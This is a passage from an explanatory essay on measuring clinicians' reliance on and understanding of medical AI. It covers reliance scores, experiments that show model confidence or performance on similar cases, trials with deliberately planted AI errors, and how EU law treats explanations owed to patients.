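4. A second group does the same with the answers alone, because some people will predict well without any explanation.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase design that could replace the second group. The design tests whether people predict a model's behavior better after seeing its explanations than before.

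When doctors are tested on whether they can predict a model's answers, the hardest part is choosing cases in which medical knowledge gives the wrong prediction. If the model is sound, a good cardiologist can predict its answers without understanding it. The pneumonia models would make an excellent test because they predict a lower risk for patients who also have asthma. A doctor relying on medical knowledge would say that asthma raises the predicted risk, and only a doctor who understood the model would say that it lowers it.

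The same doctor should also be able to recognise when the system is wrong. To test this, researchers plant errors among the system's outputs and count how many the doctor rejects. They must also count how often the doctor rejects correct outputs, since a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error.

### A reliance score on ten cases

Suppose a doctor diagnoses ten patients, sees the software's advice for each, and then gives a final diagnosis. All the results are invented.

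| Cases | First diagnosis | Advice | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Right | Right | Right |
| 4, 5, 6 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 7 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 8 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, copied from the software |

A doctor might get five answers right alone and seven with advice from software. If the software alone also gets seven right, a doctor who copied it every time would get the same score. To tell the two doctors apart, researchers have to look at the cases where the advice could change the result.

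In cases 4 to 7 the doctor's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and the doctor switched in three of the four (75%). In cases 8 and 9 the doctor's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and the doctor kept that answer in one of the two (50%). A doctor who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, while one who always ignores it scores the reverse.

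Many experiments don't record a first diagnosis and count only agreement with the advice. By that measure, the doctor followed good advice in six cases out of seven (86%) and bad advice in two out of three (67%). But cases 1 to 3 count as following good advice although the doctor already had the answer. A doctor who made the same first diagnoses and never looked at the software would still score 43% on good advice. Counting agreement does have the advantage of registering case 10, where the doctor copied the software's mistake but lost no point because the first diagnosis was also wrong. The primary care physicians in the skin experiment were often in that position.

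Ten cases are far too few for such a score, because a single decision in case 8 or 9 moves it by 50 points. Asking people for a first diagnosis may also change how they use the advice.

Reliance scores also require someone to know the right answer. In intensive care, doctors treating sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) must decide how much fluid to give and when to start drugs that raise blood pressure, and nobody can know at the time which plan is best for that patient. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) watched 25 physicians think aloud through such cases with AI help. They argue that counting acceptances and rejections misses many effects of the AI's information, such as prompting a doctor to consider an alternative or resolve a contradiction in the chart. A reliance score would not distinguish a physician who did this and kept the original plan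 from one who ignored the software. The criticism is fair, but describing how doctors think can't replace counting how often they follow bad advice.

### Better decisions without a feeling of understanding

People's own reports of understanding can also fail to show an improvement. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 American adults, recruited online, to judge from details in census data whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone. The other four saw the predictions of a model that was right 80% of the time. One of these groups saw only the predictions, one was also told the 80% figure beforehand, one also saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and one also saw how often the model had been right about similar people.

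To produce the last figure, the team trained a decision tree to predict the first model's mistakes. Each branch ends in a group of similar people, and the software reports the share of the group that the first model classified correctly. The tree was not very accurate, at 66% on a balanced set where guessing gives 50%.

Eight of the 40 predictions were wrong. For four of these, the model's confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both below 80%, which was a useful warning. For the other four, both were above 80%, which encouraged people to accept a wrong prediction.

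*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), a later article by the same team, applies the results to physicians. Stating the model's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its record on similar cases did. The participants who decided better did not report understanding the system better. If the team had relied only on a questionnaire about understanding, it would have concluded that the information had no effect.

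The two articles are not fully consistent. Behzad and colleagues wrote in 2025 that any information about the model's performance, which seems to include its overall accuracy, improved decisions compared with no information. The articles may compare the groups differently. The team randomly assigned participants only among the four groups with help and recruited the group without help separately, so comparisons among the four are more trustworthy.

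Wang's largest reported benefit is also surprising. It came where the model was wrong but confident, and the record on similar people looked reassuring in those cases too. The record may have been less reassuring than the confidence score, or seeing it may have encouraged people to think harder in general.

Wang suggests that people learn when to trust a system through exposure rather than explanation. Participants in the experiment had plenty of exposure, since they learned whether they had been right after every decision, including in ten practice rounds. Doctors seldom get feedback that fast. People who know which predictions to doubt also understand something useful about the system, even if they don't think of it as understanding. Asking participants to pick out the predictions most likely to be wrong might have revealed this understanding.

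These participants were not clinicians and nobody's health was at stake, so the result is only suggestive for medicine. Showing doctors a model's record on similar cases would be sensible, but that record can be misleading. In the Pittsburgh data, patients with asthma died less often, so the models' record on similar patients would have looked excellent for the people it was most dangerous to send home.

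### Errors planted for doctors

Several experiments have tested whether clinicians notice a system's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues used a deliberately biased model, and in the Pavia experiment half of the predictions were wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues that made the errors easier to catch. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six written cases and could consult an AI system. For half of the physicians, all of its advice was accurate. For the other half, three of the six suggestions contained planted errors.

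In one case, a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, as evidence, but the physicians had been given no such test result. This is a good planted error because a careful reader can catch it from the case notes, without knowing anything about the software.

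The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, the gap on each would be about 23 points. As Bihorac notes, the trial can't show how much the course helped, because everybody took it. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. The average score is an indirect measure of whether physicians noticed the errors. A physician may miss the invented test and still reach the right diagnosis from the antibodies, or spot it and get the diagnosis wrong. Asking physicians to mark whatever they thought was false would have measured this directly.

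Researchers have mostly neglected the other half of clinicians' understanding, which is whether they can predict the system's output when a case changes. Neither Jabbour and colleagues nor Spitzer and colleagues asked clinicians to make such predictions. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*, the experiment with medical students and members of the public, came somewhat closer. It tested how well participants understood explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates cancer risk, separately from how well they thought they understood them. Software developers have little reason to run such tests while a rating from an LLM judge costs almost nothing and is usually favourable.

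### What the law asks for

European law makes the choice of measure a practical question for hospitals. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to give the people affected clear and meaningful explanations of decisions those systems shape (Ankolekar, 2026, *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*). Many clinical systems will count as high-risk. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing.

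Neither law defines a meaningful explanation. A clinician normally makes the final decision, so under the GDPR it may not count as automated. Human oversight, which should protect patients, can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. If the clinician deferred to the software, the patient gets neither an independent judgement nor an explanation of the software's output.

A hospital could formally comply by printing a SHAP chart, or a fluent narrative with a high score from an LLM judge. Ankolekar would instead judge an explanation by whether patients can use it. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with the health information they need, and more technical detail can overwhelm patients and lead them to defer to the doctor. Ankolekar proposes telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is in practical terms, where it is known to perform badly, and what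 the alternatives are. Hospitals could then ask patients about these points after the appointment to check that they understood.

This tests what readers understand, and it is much easier to run than asking patients to predict what the software will do. It would not detect a false explanation of how the software works, because a patient could answer all four questions correctly without knowing what the software had looked at. That understanding may still be enough for somebody deciding whether to have a biopsy, provided that a clinician or the hospital has checked what the test does not cover.
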